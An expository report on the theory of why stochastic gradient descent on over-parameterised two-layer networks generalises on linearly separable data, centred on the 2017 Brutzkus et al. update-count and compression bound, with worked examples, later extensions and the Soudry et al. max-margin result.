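# SGD on linearly separable data: the generalisation theorem of Brutzkus et al. (2017) and later results on implicit bias

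## Background: why a network that can memorise its data may still generalise

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to train a neural network. It changes the network's weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the error on one or a few training examples. Networks trained this way often have more weights than examples, enough to memorise the training set. Classical statistics gives little reason to expect such networks to do well on new data, yet many do. A leading explanation is that SGD has an implicit bias, meaning that among the many weight settings that fit the training data perfectly, it tends to reach ones that also work on new data. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues, 2017) gave the first guarantee that an oversized network classifier trained with SGD will generalise.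 The theorem covers data that a straight boundary can divide, which is among the easiest kinds to classify, and much of the later debate is about how far such results extend beyond that setting.

### Four points in a plane

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to every possible input. In a small example, the training points (2, 1) and (1, 2) have the label +1, and (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) have the label −1. A linear classifier has a weight vector w, computes the score f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and predicts the sign of the score. The inputs with score zero form the boundary, which is a line through the origin. With w = (1, 1), the positive points score 3 and the negative points score −3, so the training error, the fraction of training points with the wrong prediction, is zero. Data are linearly separable if some linear classifier has zero training error on them.

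When a classifier is used, what matters is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source as its training set. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call this the true risk in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Test error, measured on examples kept out of training, estimates it. A classifier generalises when its test error is close to its training error, so one with zero training error generalises when its test error is low.

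The perceptron, which Rosenblatt published in 1958, is an early training method for linear classifiers and a close relative of SGD. It starts at w = 0, goes through the examples one at a time, and adds y·x to w whenever the current w gets an example (x, y) wrong, counting a score of zero as wrong. Novikoff proved a bound on the number of mistakes in 1962. In the version given by Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013) in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, if no example is longer than r, and some line through the origin separates the labels with every example at least ρ away from it, the perceptron makes at most r²/ρ² updates, whatever the order of the examples. The bound does not include the number of coordinates. For the four points, r² is 5 and the best line has ρ² = 4.5, so the perceptron can make only one update. If it starts with (2, 1), it moves to w = (2, 1) and then classifies all four points correctly.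 A mistake bound also leads to a bound on test error. When the method is run over T examples, one of the classifiers it passes through has, with high probability, a true risk of at most the number of mistakes divided by T, plus a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

SGD reduces a loss, a number that grows as a score gets worse, by following its slope. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is exactly zero once an example is correct with a score of at least 1. For a linear classifier with this loss, an SGD step on one example adds η·y·x to w if y f(x) is below 1 and otherwise does nothing, where η is the step size. The perceptron makes the same update, but only when the example is misclassified. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))), shrinks exponentially as the score grows but never reaches zero. On the four points, the average logistic loss is 0.049 at w = (1, 1) and 0.0025 at w =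 (2, 2), which gives the same line. As Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) stress in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, this loss therefore has no minimum at any finite w on separable data, and the weights have to grow forever to drive it to zero. This report also often refers to gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step, and gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps that is easier to analyse.

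A two-layer network computes f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + … + v_mσ(w_m·x), where each of the m hidden units has its own weight vector and σ is a nonlinear activation function. The ReLU is σ(z) = max(0, z). The Leaky ReLU is max(αz, z) with α between 0 and 1, so it lets a fraction of a negative input through. A ReLU unit with a negative input has zero slope and gets no update from that example, while a Leaky ReLU unit always has some slope. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, two ReLU units can reproduce any linear classifier, so a wide network can represent all the linear classifiers and many nonlinear ones. With 100 hidden units, it has 200 first-layer weights for our four examples, which makes it heavily overparameterised.

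### The puzzle as it stood in 2017

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained an Inception-type image network with 1,649,402 weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and about 89% on test images. When they replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same settings, training accuracy was still 100%, but test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what random guessing would give. Training accuracy also reached 100% when they replaced the images with pure noise.

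They also proved by construction that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct points in d dimensions. They project the points onto a direction in which no two coincide and put one hidden unit's threshold just below each projected point. Each unit is then off for all the points before its own, so the equations for the output weights are triangular and can be solved one at a time. For the four points in the plane, ten weights are enough to fit any of the sixteen possible labellings.

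This was hard to explain with the existing theory, which bounded the gap between training and test error by the richness of the whole family of classifiers. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. For lines through the origin in the plane, it is 2. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) showed that for ReLU networks with W weights and L layers, it grows roughly as W·L·log W. Such a bound is informative only when the number of examples is well above the VC dimension, but the network had 1.6 million weights and only 50,000 training images. Explicit regularisation (penalties and other devices that keep a network from fitting the training data too closely) did not explain the result either, since the same network still classified 85.75% of the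 test images correctly without data augmentation or weight decay.

As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, the part of the family that SGD can reach is also enormous, because the same SGD fitted random labels perfectly. Generalisation therefore can't be explained by saying that SGD reaches only a small part of the family. When the labels do follow a pattern, training must tend to find a fit that continues the pattern, even though fits that don't are available. The older bounds did not take the training method into account, which Brutzkus and colleagues named as the main defect of those bounds.

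### Implicit bias

Implicit bias is a training method's preference for some zero-error solutions over others, even though the loss contains no term for it. The four points show why such a preference must exist. Here are three weight vectors with zero training error and their predictions for two new points.

| Weights w | Scores of (2, 1) and (1, 2) | Distance from the boundary to the nearest training point | Label for (0.5, 2) | Label for (−0.5, 2) |
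|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 and 3 | 2.12 | +1 | +1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 and 1 | 1.00 | +1 | −1 |
| (3, −1) | 5 and 1 | 0.32 | −1 | −1 |

The hinge loss is zero for all three, so SGD started at any of them would never move. Which one SGD reaches therefore depends not only on the training data but also on the starting point, the order of the examples, the step size and the loss.

Zhang and colleagues had already identified SGD's preference exactly in one case, linear regression with more weights than examples. There, SGD started from zero converges to the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest norm. They cautioned that a small norm does not fully explain generalisation. On handwritten digits, preprocessing halved the test error of such a fit from 1.2% to 0.6%, even though the norm rose from about 220 to 390.

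That caution applies more widely, because an explanation by implicit bias must show both which solution the method picks and why that solution does well on new data. For linear classifiers, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) supplies the second part by pointing to standard bounds under which a boundary far from the training points generalises. For nonlinear networks, it is much less clear that the known bounds are tight enough to be informative in practice. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that calling the chosen solution "simple" often hides this gap without explaining why the solution generalises. I think the table gives a small example, since whether (0.5, 2) really belongs with the positives depends on where the data come from.

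Later work has also questioned the 2017 inference that the training method must be part of the explanation. Perhaps most networks that fit the data perfectly also generalise, so that any method that finds a fit will do. Experiments on this have given conflicting results. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved results for matrix factorisation, in which a chain of weight matrices has to reconstruct an unknown matrix from a few measurements. They compared gradient descent with guess-and-check, which draws weights at random until a draw happens to fit. As the matrices get wider, guess-and-check deteriorates until it does no better than a draw that disregards the data, so gradient descent is provably needed in that case. As the chain gets longer, guess-and-check approaches perfect generalisation, though the proof of this half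 assumes linear activations. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) considered a ReLU network drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data, with weights inside a fixed range. They proved that it generalises if a much smaller network also explains the data, because the small network sits inside the large architecture in exponentially many ways. Their error bound grows with w·d·W·D/n, for a small network of width w and depth d inside one of width W and depth D, so it still worsens as the large network grows. The architecture may well explain some of the generalisation that was attributed to SGD, but it is still worth asking which fit SGD selects.

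### Two meanings of margin

Most of the answers use the word "margin", which has two meanings. The normalised margin is the smallest correct score on the training set after dividing out the size of the weights. For a linear classifier, this is the minimum of y(w·x)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The distance to the boundary is how far an input must move before its predicted class changes. For a linear classifier, the distance from x to the line w·x = 0 is |w·x|/‖w‖, and |w·x| equals y(w·x) when x is correctly classified. So if a linear classifier gets every training point right, its normalised margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. On the four points, w = (1, 1) has a margin of 3/√2, or about 2.12. No other line through the origin has a larger margin, so (1, 1) is the max-margin direction. The shortest w that gives every example a correct score of at least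 1 points in the same direction. Here it is (1/3, 1/3), and its length is 1/2.12.

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. Its normalised margin is the smallest correct score divided by the L-th power of the length of the full weight vector. This margin need not agree with the distance from the data to the decision boundary. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies the small network f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂), for which L is 1, with a negative example at −1 and a positive one at 1.

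- With (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) = (1, 0, −1, 0) the boundary lies at 0, so the distance is 1, the best possible. The normalised margin is 1/√2 = 0.71.
- With (0.5, 0.6, −0.5, 0.5) the boundary lies at −0.1 and the distance drops to 0.9. The normalised margin rises to 0.85.

A change of weights can thus improve either the normalised margin or the distance while worsening the other. However, *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) cites a result that for fully connected networks the normalised margin is a lower bound on the distance. A large normalised margin therefore guarantees some distance, but the distance may also be large when the normalised margin is small.

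### Simple and complex features

Networks that fit the same data can also differ in the kind of feature they use, which the four-point dataset does not show. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, call a feature simpler when a boundary with fewer linear pieces is enough to predict the label from it. Their simplest case is a single coordinate with the positives between 0.1 and 1 and the negatives between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold at zero separates them. Their complex features are slabs, in which the labels alternate along the coordinate. With three slabs, the negatives might be at 0 and the positives at −1 and 1. No single threshold separates those, but the function |x| − ½, which has two linear pieces, does. Five slabs require four pieces.

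Both coordinates of the four points are simple features, and either one alone gives the label. We can add a third coordinate, so that the positives become (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, −1) and the negatives become (−2, −1, 0) and (−1, −2, 0). The third coordinate also determines every label, and a small ReLU network can use it by computing |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). A network that relies on the first two coordinates and one that relies on the third both have zero training error. Their predictions differ if the first two coordinates stop agreeing with the label where the model is used, in which case those coordinates were a shortcut. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features and neglect complex ones.

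Brutzkus and colleagues bound the test error of a Leaky ReLU network trained with SGD, and their bound does not depend on the network's width. Soudry and colleagues show that gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the max-margin direction. Ji and Telgarsky extend that analysis to data that is not linearly separable. Chizat and Bach extend margin maximisation to two-layer networks of infinite width (reviewed in Bach and Chizat, 2021, *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*). Shah and colleagues report networks that use only the simplest feature, even when more complex features predict the label just as well.

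## The 2017 theorem of Brutzkus et al.: SGD on an oversized two-layer network

The perceptron bound limits how many corrections a linear classifier needs, and few corrections mean a low test error. Brutzkus and colleagues extended both steps of this argument to a two-layer network of any width. They posted the result in 2017 and presented it at ICLR in 2018, so later papers often date it to 2018. They chose data that a linear classifier can separate in order to find out whether a large network's spare capacity does any harm.

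### The setting

The theorem assumes that every input x has length at most 1 and that some vector w* gives y(w*·x) ≥ 1 for every example the source can produce. Every example therefore lies at least 1/‖w*‖ from the boundary of w*, so a longer w* allows a narrower gap between the classes. With ‖w*‖ = 10, the gap on each side is at least 0.1. The four points of the previous section meet both conditions once we divide them by √5, and the shortest w* then has length 1.05. The theorem assumes nothing else about the distribution of the inputs, whereas some earlier convergence results for oversized networks required Gaussian inputs.

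The network has 2k hidden units and computes

f(x) = v[σ(w₁·x) + … + σ(w_k·x)] − v[σ(u₁·x) + … + σ(u_k·x)],

where σ is the Leaky ReLU, max(αz, z). SGD trains the vectors w_i and u_i, and the output weights stay at v and −v throughout. This costs little generality. Multiplying a hidden unit's weight vector by 3 has the same effect as multiplying its output weight by 3, so a network of this form with 2k units can reproduce any two-layer network with k units and whatever output weights.

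Training uses the hinge loss and a constant step size η. At each step SGD draws one training example at random. If the example's score already has the correct sign and a size of at least 1, nothing changes. Otherwise SGD adds ηv·s·y·x to each w_i and subtracts ηv·s·y·x from each u_i, where s is 1 if the unit's input (w_i·x or u_i·x) is zero or positive and α if it is negative. Only these changes count as updates here. There can be many more steps than updates, because late in training most draws are examples that SGD has already fitted. If one example in a million is still unfitted, SGD needs a million draws on average to find it.

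### A limit on the number of updates

The loss is not a convex function of the weights, so a descent method could in principle get stuck. A network with one unit of each sign shows the non-convexity. Take v = 1 and an input x with the label −1. With w = x and u = x, the output is 0 and the loss is 1. With w = x and u = −x, the loss is 1 + (1 + α)‖x‖². Halfway between the two, at w = x and u = 0, the loss is 1 + ‖x‖², which is more than the average of the two losses, while a convex function's value at a midpoint is never more than the average of its values at the endpoints.

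Even so, every critical point of the training loss is a global minimum. Let W be the weight vectors of all the hidden units stacked into one long vector, and let W* be the same stack with every w_i replaced by w* and every u_i by −w*. An SGD update on an example that scores below 1 moves each of the 2k units by yx times a factor of at least ηvα, with the sign reversed for the u_i. Since y(w*·x) ≥ 1, the whole update has an inner product of at least 2kηvα with W*. The updates from different examples therefore cannot cancel, because each has a positive inner product with the same vector. So the gradient is zero only when no example scores below 1, and then the loss is zero too.

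That alone does not show that SGD gets there, or how soon. To show both, Brutzkus and colleagues adapt the classical perceptron proof and compare two quantities. The first is the overlap W·W*, which grows by at least 2kηvα with every update, and so at least linearly in the number of updates t.

The other is the length of W. Each update changes ‖W‖² by twice the inner product of W with the update, plus the squared length of the update. A Leaky ReLU's output equals its slope times its input, so the inner product is η·y·f(x). This is less than η, because updates occur only on examples with a score below 1. The squared length of the update is at most 2kη²v². So ‖W‖² grows by at most 2η + 2kη²v² per update, and ‖W‖ grows no faster than √t.

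By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so W·W* ≤ ‖W‖·‖W*‖. The left side grows like t and the right side like √t, which can only go on for so long. If the weights start at zero, the inequality reads

2kηvα·t ≤ √(2k)·‖w*‖·√(t(2η + 2kη²v²)),

and solving for t gives t ≤ ‖w*‖²/α² + ‖w*‖²/(kηv²α²). Starting weights other than zero add two more terms. If no hidden unit starts with a weight vector longer than R, SGD reaches zero training loss after at most

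M = ‖w*‖²/α² + ‖w*‖²/(kηv²α²) + √(R(8k²η²v² + 8ηk))·‖w*‖^1.5 / (2k(ηvα)^1.5) + 2R‖w*‖/(ηvα)

updates. Brutzkus and colleagues then set both R and v to 1/√(2k), which resembles common practice. With this choice k drops out:

M = ‖w*‖²/α² + 2‖w*‖²/(ηα²) + √(2η² + 4η)·(‖w*‖/(ηα))^1.5 + 2‖w*‖/(ηα).

For ‖w*‖ = 10, α = 0.5 and η = 1, the four terms are 400, 800, 219 and 40. SGD therefore makes at most 1,459 updates, regardless of the number of hidden units. The perceptron would make at most 100 on the same data. On the four rescaled points, the upper bound is 25 updates for the network and one for the perceptron.

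The bound is independent of the width only if the starting weights shrink along with the output weights. If v were 1/√(2k) but every hidden unit started with a weight vector of length 1, the last term would be 2√(2k)·‖w*‖/(ηα), so the bound would grow with the width.

The dependence on ‖w*‖² is harder to avoid. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) constructed datasets on which any method that learns a linear classifier from gradients alone needs at least a constant times ‖w*‖² steps to separate the classes. The perceptron's worst-case number of steps is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, and for fixed α and η the network's bound has the same order.

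### From few updates to low test error

Only the examples that cause updates affect the trained weights. Anyone who has the starting weights and an ordered list of those examples can rebuild the trained network exactly by replaying the list. In the case above, the starting weights and a list of at most 1,459 example numbers determine the network, even if it has ten million weights. Brutzkus et al. use this to bound the test error, with a compression argument that goes back to Littlestone and Warmuth (1986).

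The argument is short when the training error is zero. If a list of M example numbers is chosen before looking at the data, the resulting network does not depend on the other n − M training examples. If its true risk is above ε, it therefore classifies all of those examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n − M). There are about n^M possible lists, so the probability that at least one gives a network with true risk above ε that still fits all the remaining examples is at most about n^M·(1 − ε)^(n − M). Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained network has true risk at most about (M log n + log(1/δ))/(n − M).

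Brutzkus and colleagues use a general version of this bound, which also allows for training errors and has larger constants. Their theorem says that if n is at least 2M, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and the starting weights, SGD reaches zero training loss with a test error of at most

(8M/n)·log(n/δ).

Neither the number of hidden units nor the number of input coordinates appears in the bound. Since M does not depend on the training set size n, the bound shrinks roughly as 1/n.

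The theorem shows that extra width does not weaken the guarantee, but the guarantee is loose. With M = 1,459 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the error rate is about 0.22 for a million training examples. For 100,000 it is 1.9, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound falls below one half, the error rate of a coin flip, only at about 410,000 examples. Much of the looseness comes from the constants, since the formula for zero training error gives about 0.02 for a million examples and 0.17 for 100,000. But even with that formula, the guarantee is weaker than the one for the perceptron, a much simpler method. The perceptron makes at most 100 updates, so its bound is 0.012 for 100,000 examples.

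The compression argument depends on the hinge loss. With the logistic loss, every example changes the network slightly each time SGD draws it, however well the network already classifies it, so the list of examples that cause a change would never stop growing.

### Why larger steps improve the bound

Most terms of M shrink as η grows, and none increases. For ‖w*‖ = 10 and α = 0.5, the effect is large.

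| Step size η | Limit on updates M | Bound on test error for n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,633 | above 1 |
| 1 | 1,459 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 528 | 0.08 |
| towards infinity | 400 | 0.06 |

This is surprising, because training with very large steps often fails in practice. In this network, however, dividing all the hidden weights by η divides every score by η and changes no prediction. After this rescaling, every update has the same size whatever η is, the starting weights have length at most R/η, and an example stops causing updates once its score reaches 1/η. A larger η is thus equivalent to starting closer to zero and requiring a smaller score. As η grows without bound, only misclassified examples cause updates, as with the perceptron, and M approaches the perceptron's bound divided by α². With a small η, SGD may use many updates to undo the starting weights and raise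 the scores of examples that it already classifies correctly.

Brutzkus and colleagues warn that the bound covers the worst possible order of examples, so the η that gives the best bound may not work best in practice. They put more emphasis on the fact that the theorem holds for every η. Later work sometimes gets this wrong. For example, *SGD with Large Learning Rates* (Emmanouilidis, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the theorem as a result for sufficiently small steps.

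There is also a lower bound, since on some data SGD needs at least on the order of ‖w*‖/η + ‖w*‖² updates. The example has d inputs, all labelled +1, each with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest zero. Here w* = (1, …, 1), so ‖w*‖² = d. The inputs are orthogonal, so an update on one doesn't change the scores of the others, and SGD has to update on each at least once. If all the hidden units also start out pointing the wrong way, turning them around takes on the order of ‖w*‖/η further updates. For ‖w*‖ = 10 this gives a minimum of 100 updates, while the upper bound with α = 0.5 and η = 1 is 1,459. Despite this gap, the upper bound's dependence on ‖w*‖ cannot be improved by much. In this example a very large η is best, since SGD then makes one update per input and ends with a network that classifies exactly as w* does.

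### Bad fits that SGD avoids

A wide enough network of this form can fit any labels, as can the ReLU networks of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues. A network can therefore fit the training data and still do badly on new data, which is why the theorem's guarantee for SGD matters. Brutzkus and colleagues show that k = 2⌈n/(2d − 2)⌉ suffices for almost any n points in d dimensions, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 3,000 points in 784 dimensions, k = 4 is enough, or eight hidden units.

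A wide enough network can fit the training set together with the test points given the wrong labels. It then has zero training loss but misclassifies every test point, and SGD started at these weights would stay there. The theorem excludes this case by requiring starting weights that have small norm and do not depend on the training data. The guarantee therefore depends on the starting weights as well as on SGD, and it would fail for SGD from arbitrary weights.

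Brutzkus and colleagues checked the effect on 4,000 linearly separable images of the handwritten digits 3 and 5 from MNIST. They trained on 3,000 of the images and tested on the other 1,000. As in the theorem, the networks used Leaky ReLU units, and SGD trained only the first layer, one example per step. They tried 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units and averaged 40 runs for each. At all three widths, SGD reached zero training loss and the networks generalised well. Brutzkus and colleagues call only the two larger networks overparameterised, but even the smallest has 7,840 first-layer weights for 3,000 training images.

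The experiment supports the claim that width does no harm, but it barely tests the bound. With 3,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is below 1 only if M is below 30, which would require a much wider gap between the classes than in the worked example. The theorem only partly explains why the networks did well.

### What changes with the ReLU

The proof requires the activation function to have a positive slope at every hidden unit for every example. As α shrinks, so does the guaranteed growth of the overlap. In the worked example, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 raises M from 1,459 to about 32,650. At α = 0, where the Leaky ReLU becomes the ReLU, the bound is infinite.

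This is more than a weakness of the proof, because for any finite separable dataset, Brutzkus and colleagues construct ReLU weights that form a local minimum with an average loss of at least one half. They pick a direction ŵ for which ŵ·x is negative on at least half of the examples and zero on none. Every unit with a positive output weight gets the vector cŵ + w*, and every unit with a negative one gets cŵ − w*, with c large enough that the sign of ŵ·x determines which units are on. On an example with ŵ·x > 0, all the units are on, the cŵ terms cancel, and the w* terms classify the example correctly with a score above 1. On an example with ŵ·x < 0, all the units are off, so the output is zero, the loss is 1, and the gradient is zero, and SGD makes no update. Small changes to the weights leave the same units on and off, so they can't lower the loss. On the four points, ŵ = (1, 0) would give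 a network that fits the two positive examples but never learns the two negative ones.

Whether SGD ends up in such a place depends on the starting weights, and a wider network can make it less likely. In the earlier example, there are d orthogonal inputs, each with one coordinate equal to 1 and the label +1. If the starting weights are drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero, an input is lost when all k units with positive output weights start with a negative response to it, which happens with probability 2^(−k). Later updates cannot fix this, because updates on the other inputs do not change the weights for its coordinate. SGD reaches zero loss exactly when no input is lost.

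Brutzkus and colleagues derive two thresholds from this. If k is at most log₂(d/ln(1/δ)), SGD gets stuck with probability at least 1 − δ. If k is at least log₂(2d/δ), it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ. For d = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, SGD fails for k up to 7 and succeeds from k = 18 on, each with probability at least 99%. Between these values, the outcome depends on chance. At k = 10, the chance that no input is lost is (1 − 2^(−10))^1000, or about 38%.

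In this example a wide network is easier to train than a narrow one, even though the narrow one could also represent the answer. But the dataset is very special, because its inputs do not interact. Brutzkus and colleagues expected similar guarantees to hold for wide ReLU networks in general but did not prove any.

Wang, Giannakis and Chen (2018), in *Learning ReLU Networks on Linearly Separable Data*, instead changed the training method. Their version of SGD adds random noise to the test of whether a hidden unit counts as on for the current example. A unit that is off can then still be updated, so SGD can leave the flat regions. They proved that this method trains two-layer ReLU networks on separable data to zero loss, though the bound on the number of updates is larger than for the Leaky ReLU. Their result is therefore only weak evidence about whether ordinary SGD would have succeeded.

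### Wrong labels

The theorem also requires every label to agree with w*. A few wrong labels can make the data inseparable. In high dimensions the training set may remain separable despite them, but the separating vector is then usually much longer, and it does not satisfy the condition on new examples.

Frei, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width*, allowed for wrong labels. They considered Leaky ReLU networks of any width, trained from any starting weights with the logistic loss and a fresh example at every step. Let OPT be the error rate of the best linear classifier. If an adversary flips 1% of the labels of separable data, OPT is at most 0.01. They proved that SGD finds a network whose error is at most about OPT/γ if every input lies at least γ from the best boundary. For Gaussian and similar inputs without such a gap, the bound is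 about √OPT. These bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors. With OPT = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, both are about 10%, so the guaranteed error can be well above that of the best linear classifier.

The proof again compares the overlap with W* to the length of W. Wrongly labelled examples can reduce the overlap, but as long as the network's loss is well above the noise level, the correctly labelled ones outweigh them and the overlap keeps growing linearly. The argument no longer applies once the loss comes near the noise level. The guarantee therefore holds, on average over the draws, for some network reached during training, not necessarily the last one. It also requires η to be below a limit that depends on the size of the inputs.

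This leaves out networks that train until they also fit the wrong labels, as the network of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues fitted random ones. In *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) proved that even such a network can generalise, which researchers call benign overfitting. Their inputs form two clusters in p dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, and an adversary may flip a small constant fraction of the labels. The proof covers gradient descent on the logistic loss with a smoothed Leaky ReLU, again at any width. With high probability, the network classifies every training example as labelled, whether the label is right or wrong, and its test error exceeds the noise rate by at most 2·exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)), where C is a constant.

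The result holds because in very high dimensions the training inputs are almost orthogonal. Gradient descent then reduces the loss of all the examples at about the same rate, so the few mislabelled ones cannot dominate the result. This requires p to be at least a constant times n²·log(n/δ). For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, that is more than 11 million coordinates even if the constant is 1. The network can have any width, but it is very unusual for data to have so many more coordinates than examples.

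Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, reduced the required input dimension to one proportional to n. They returned to the hinge loss and used a proof close to that of Brutzkus and colleagues, though for gradient descent with small steps. Each input is the sum of a signal, which gives the true label, and noise at right angles to it. When the signal is strong enough, overfitting is benign. When it is very weak, the network fits the training set equally well but has a test error of at least 1/8. Zero training loss on separable data therefore does not by itself guarantee a low test error. In the theorem of Brutzkus and colleagues, the guarantee comes from having many more examples than updates.

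### Later bounds

Since 2018, researchers have extended the theorem's training result further than its test-error result. In *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026), Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues study the cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to more than two classes. This loss never reaches zero, so they ask how fast it falls. For two-layer networks with any step size, batch size and starting weights, they proved that the lowest expected training loss within T steps is at most of order 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. In a follow-up, Emmanouilidis, Xu and colleagues let the step size grow in proportion to the planned number of steps T and obtained a final loss of order 1/T² with high probability.

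Both results assume smooth activations whose slope stays above 1/(1 + γ), where γ is the margin between the classes. For γ = 0.1, the slope must exceed about 0.91 everywhere, which makes each hidden unit almost linear, whereas the 2017 theorem allows any slope α above zero. Neither paper bounds the test error, so neither replaces the compression bound.

Sharper bounds on test error exist for deeper networks, but they hold only under a condition on the width. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) gives nearly optimal rates for ReLU networks with L layers. Its separability condition applies to the neural tangent kernel, a linear approximation of the network around its starting weights. The proof requires a width of about L¹⁶/γ⁸, where γ is the margin under that approximation. For L = 2 and γ = 0.1, this is more than six trillion units per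 layer, before constants and logarithmic factors. The 2017 bound is still useful because it holds at every realistic width, although it covers only two-layer networks and linearly separable data, the easiest kind.

### Which function SGD learns

The 2017 theorem limits how many updates SGD makes, and its bound on test error applies to every network that SGD can produce within that limit. These networks may disagree on many inputs outside the training distribution. The proof compares W with W*, but it works for any w* that meets the separability condition, and it does not show that W ends up close to W*. With ‖w*‖ = 10, α = 0.5, η = 1 and starting weights near zero, the inequalities imply only that the cosine of the angle between W and W* is at least about √(t/1,200) after t updates. If SGD finishes after 100 updates, the angle could be as large as about 73 degrees.

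Karhadkar and colleagues narrow this down somewhat by showing that the length of the final weights is within a constant factor of the shortest that could fit the data, so the network approximately maximises the normalised margin. The constant grows as α shrinks, and many different functions can still satisfy the condition. Under further assumptions, papers such as *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) prove that the learned classifier is linear or nearly linear. In the data of Shah and colleagues, one coordinate separates the classes linearly and others separate them in more complex ways. The 2017 theorem guarantees a low test error on this data given enough examples, whichever of those coordinates the network uses.

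## Soudry et al.: gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the maximum margin

Soudry et al. studied a simpler model, the linear classifier, and showed that training approaches the maximum-margin solution. Their result depends on using losses such as the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent never stops, and the direction of the weight vector approaches the same limit from every starting point.

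### The theorem

We simplify the notation by replacing every negative example x with −x. A classifier w then gets an example right when w·x is positive. Let ŵ be the shortest vector w with w·x ≥ 1 for every training example x. The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), a classical method that explicitly searches for the boundary farthest from the training points, finds ŵ. As in the four-point example, ŵ points in the max-margin direction, and the largest possible margin is 1/‖ŵ‖.

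Soudry and colleagues proved that after t steps of gradient descent the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) grows at most like log log t. For almost all datasets it stays bounded. Since log t outgrows the remainder, the direction w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖. Gradient descent thus ends up with the same boundary as the SVM, although the loss contains no term for the margin or for the length of w.

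The training data must be linearly separable, and the loss must be smooth and fall towards zero with an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does. The step size must be below 2/(βσ²), where β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change and σ is the largest singular value of the data matrix. The loss need not be convex, and training can start from any weights. In the linear regression result of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, training had to start from zero because any part of the starting weights that the data do not affect remains in the solution. That part also remains here, but it becomes negligible relative to w as w grows.

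### Why the direction converges

Each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of every example to w. Every example has a positive inner product with ŵ, so these contributions can't cancel, just as the updates in the 2017 proof could not. The gradient is therefore nonzero at every finite w. But gradient descent with a small enough step on a smooth loss makes the gradient approach zero. This can happen only if every score grows without limit, so the weights diverge.

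As the weights grow, a few examples come to dominate the updates. Each step adds a multiple of each example x to w, and with the exponential loss e^(−w·x), that multiple is proportional to e^(−w·x). If w is close to ŵ log t after t steps, the multiple is about 1/t for an example with score 1 under ŵ and about 1/t² for one with score 2. After 1,000 steps, the second example has a thousandth of the influence of the first, and its share keeps falling. Only the examples with the smallest score, the support vectors, still affect the direction of w.

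In the limit, w must therefore point along a sum of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients. After rescaling so that the smallest score is 1, this means

ŵ = Σ αₙxₙ, with αₙ ≥ 0, and αₙ = 0 whenever ŵ·xₙ > 1.

These are the KKT conditions of the SVM problem, the first-order conditions that a solution of a constrained optimisation problem must meet. Because the SVM problem is convex, any vector that meets them is optimal, and the max-margin solution is the only one. The logarithm arises because, when w = gŵ, the support vectors make g grow at a rate proportional to e^(−g), so e^g grows linearly with t and g grows like log t.

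This sketch assumes that the direction has a limit. The full proof substitutes ŵ log t + ρ(t) into the update rule. At each step, ŵ log t grows by about ŵ/t, which cancels the main part of the gradient. Outside some degenerate cases, the remainder shrinks fast enough that its sum over all steps is finite.

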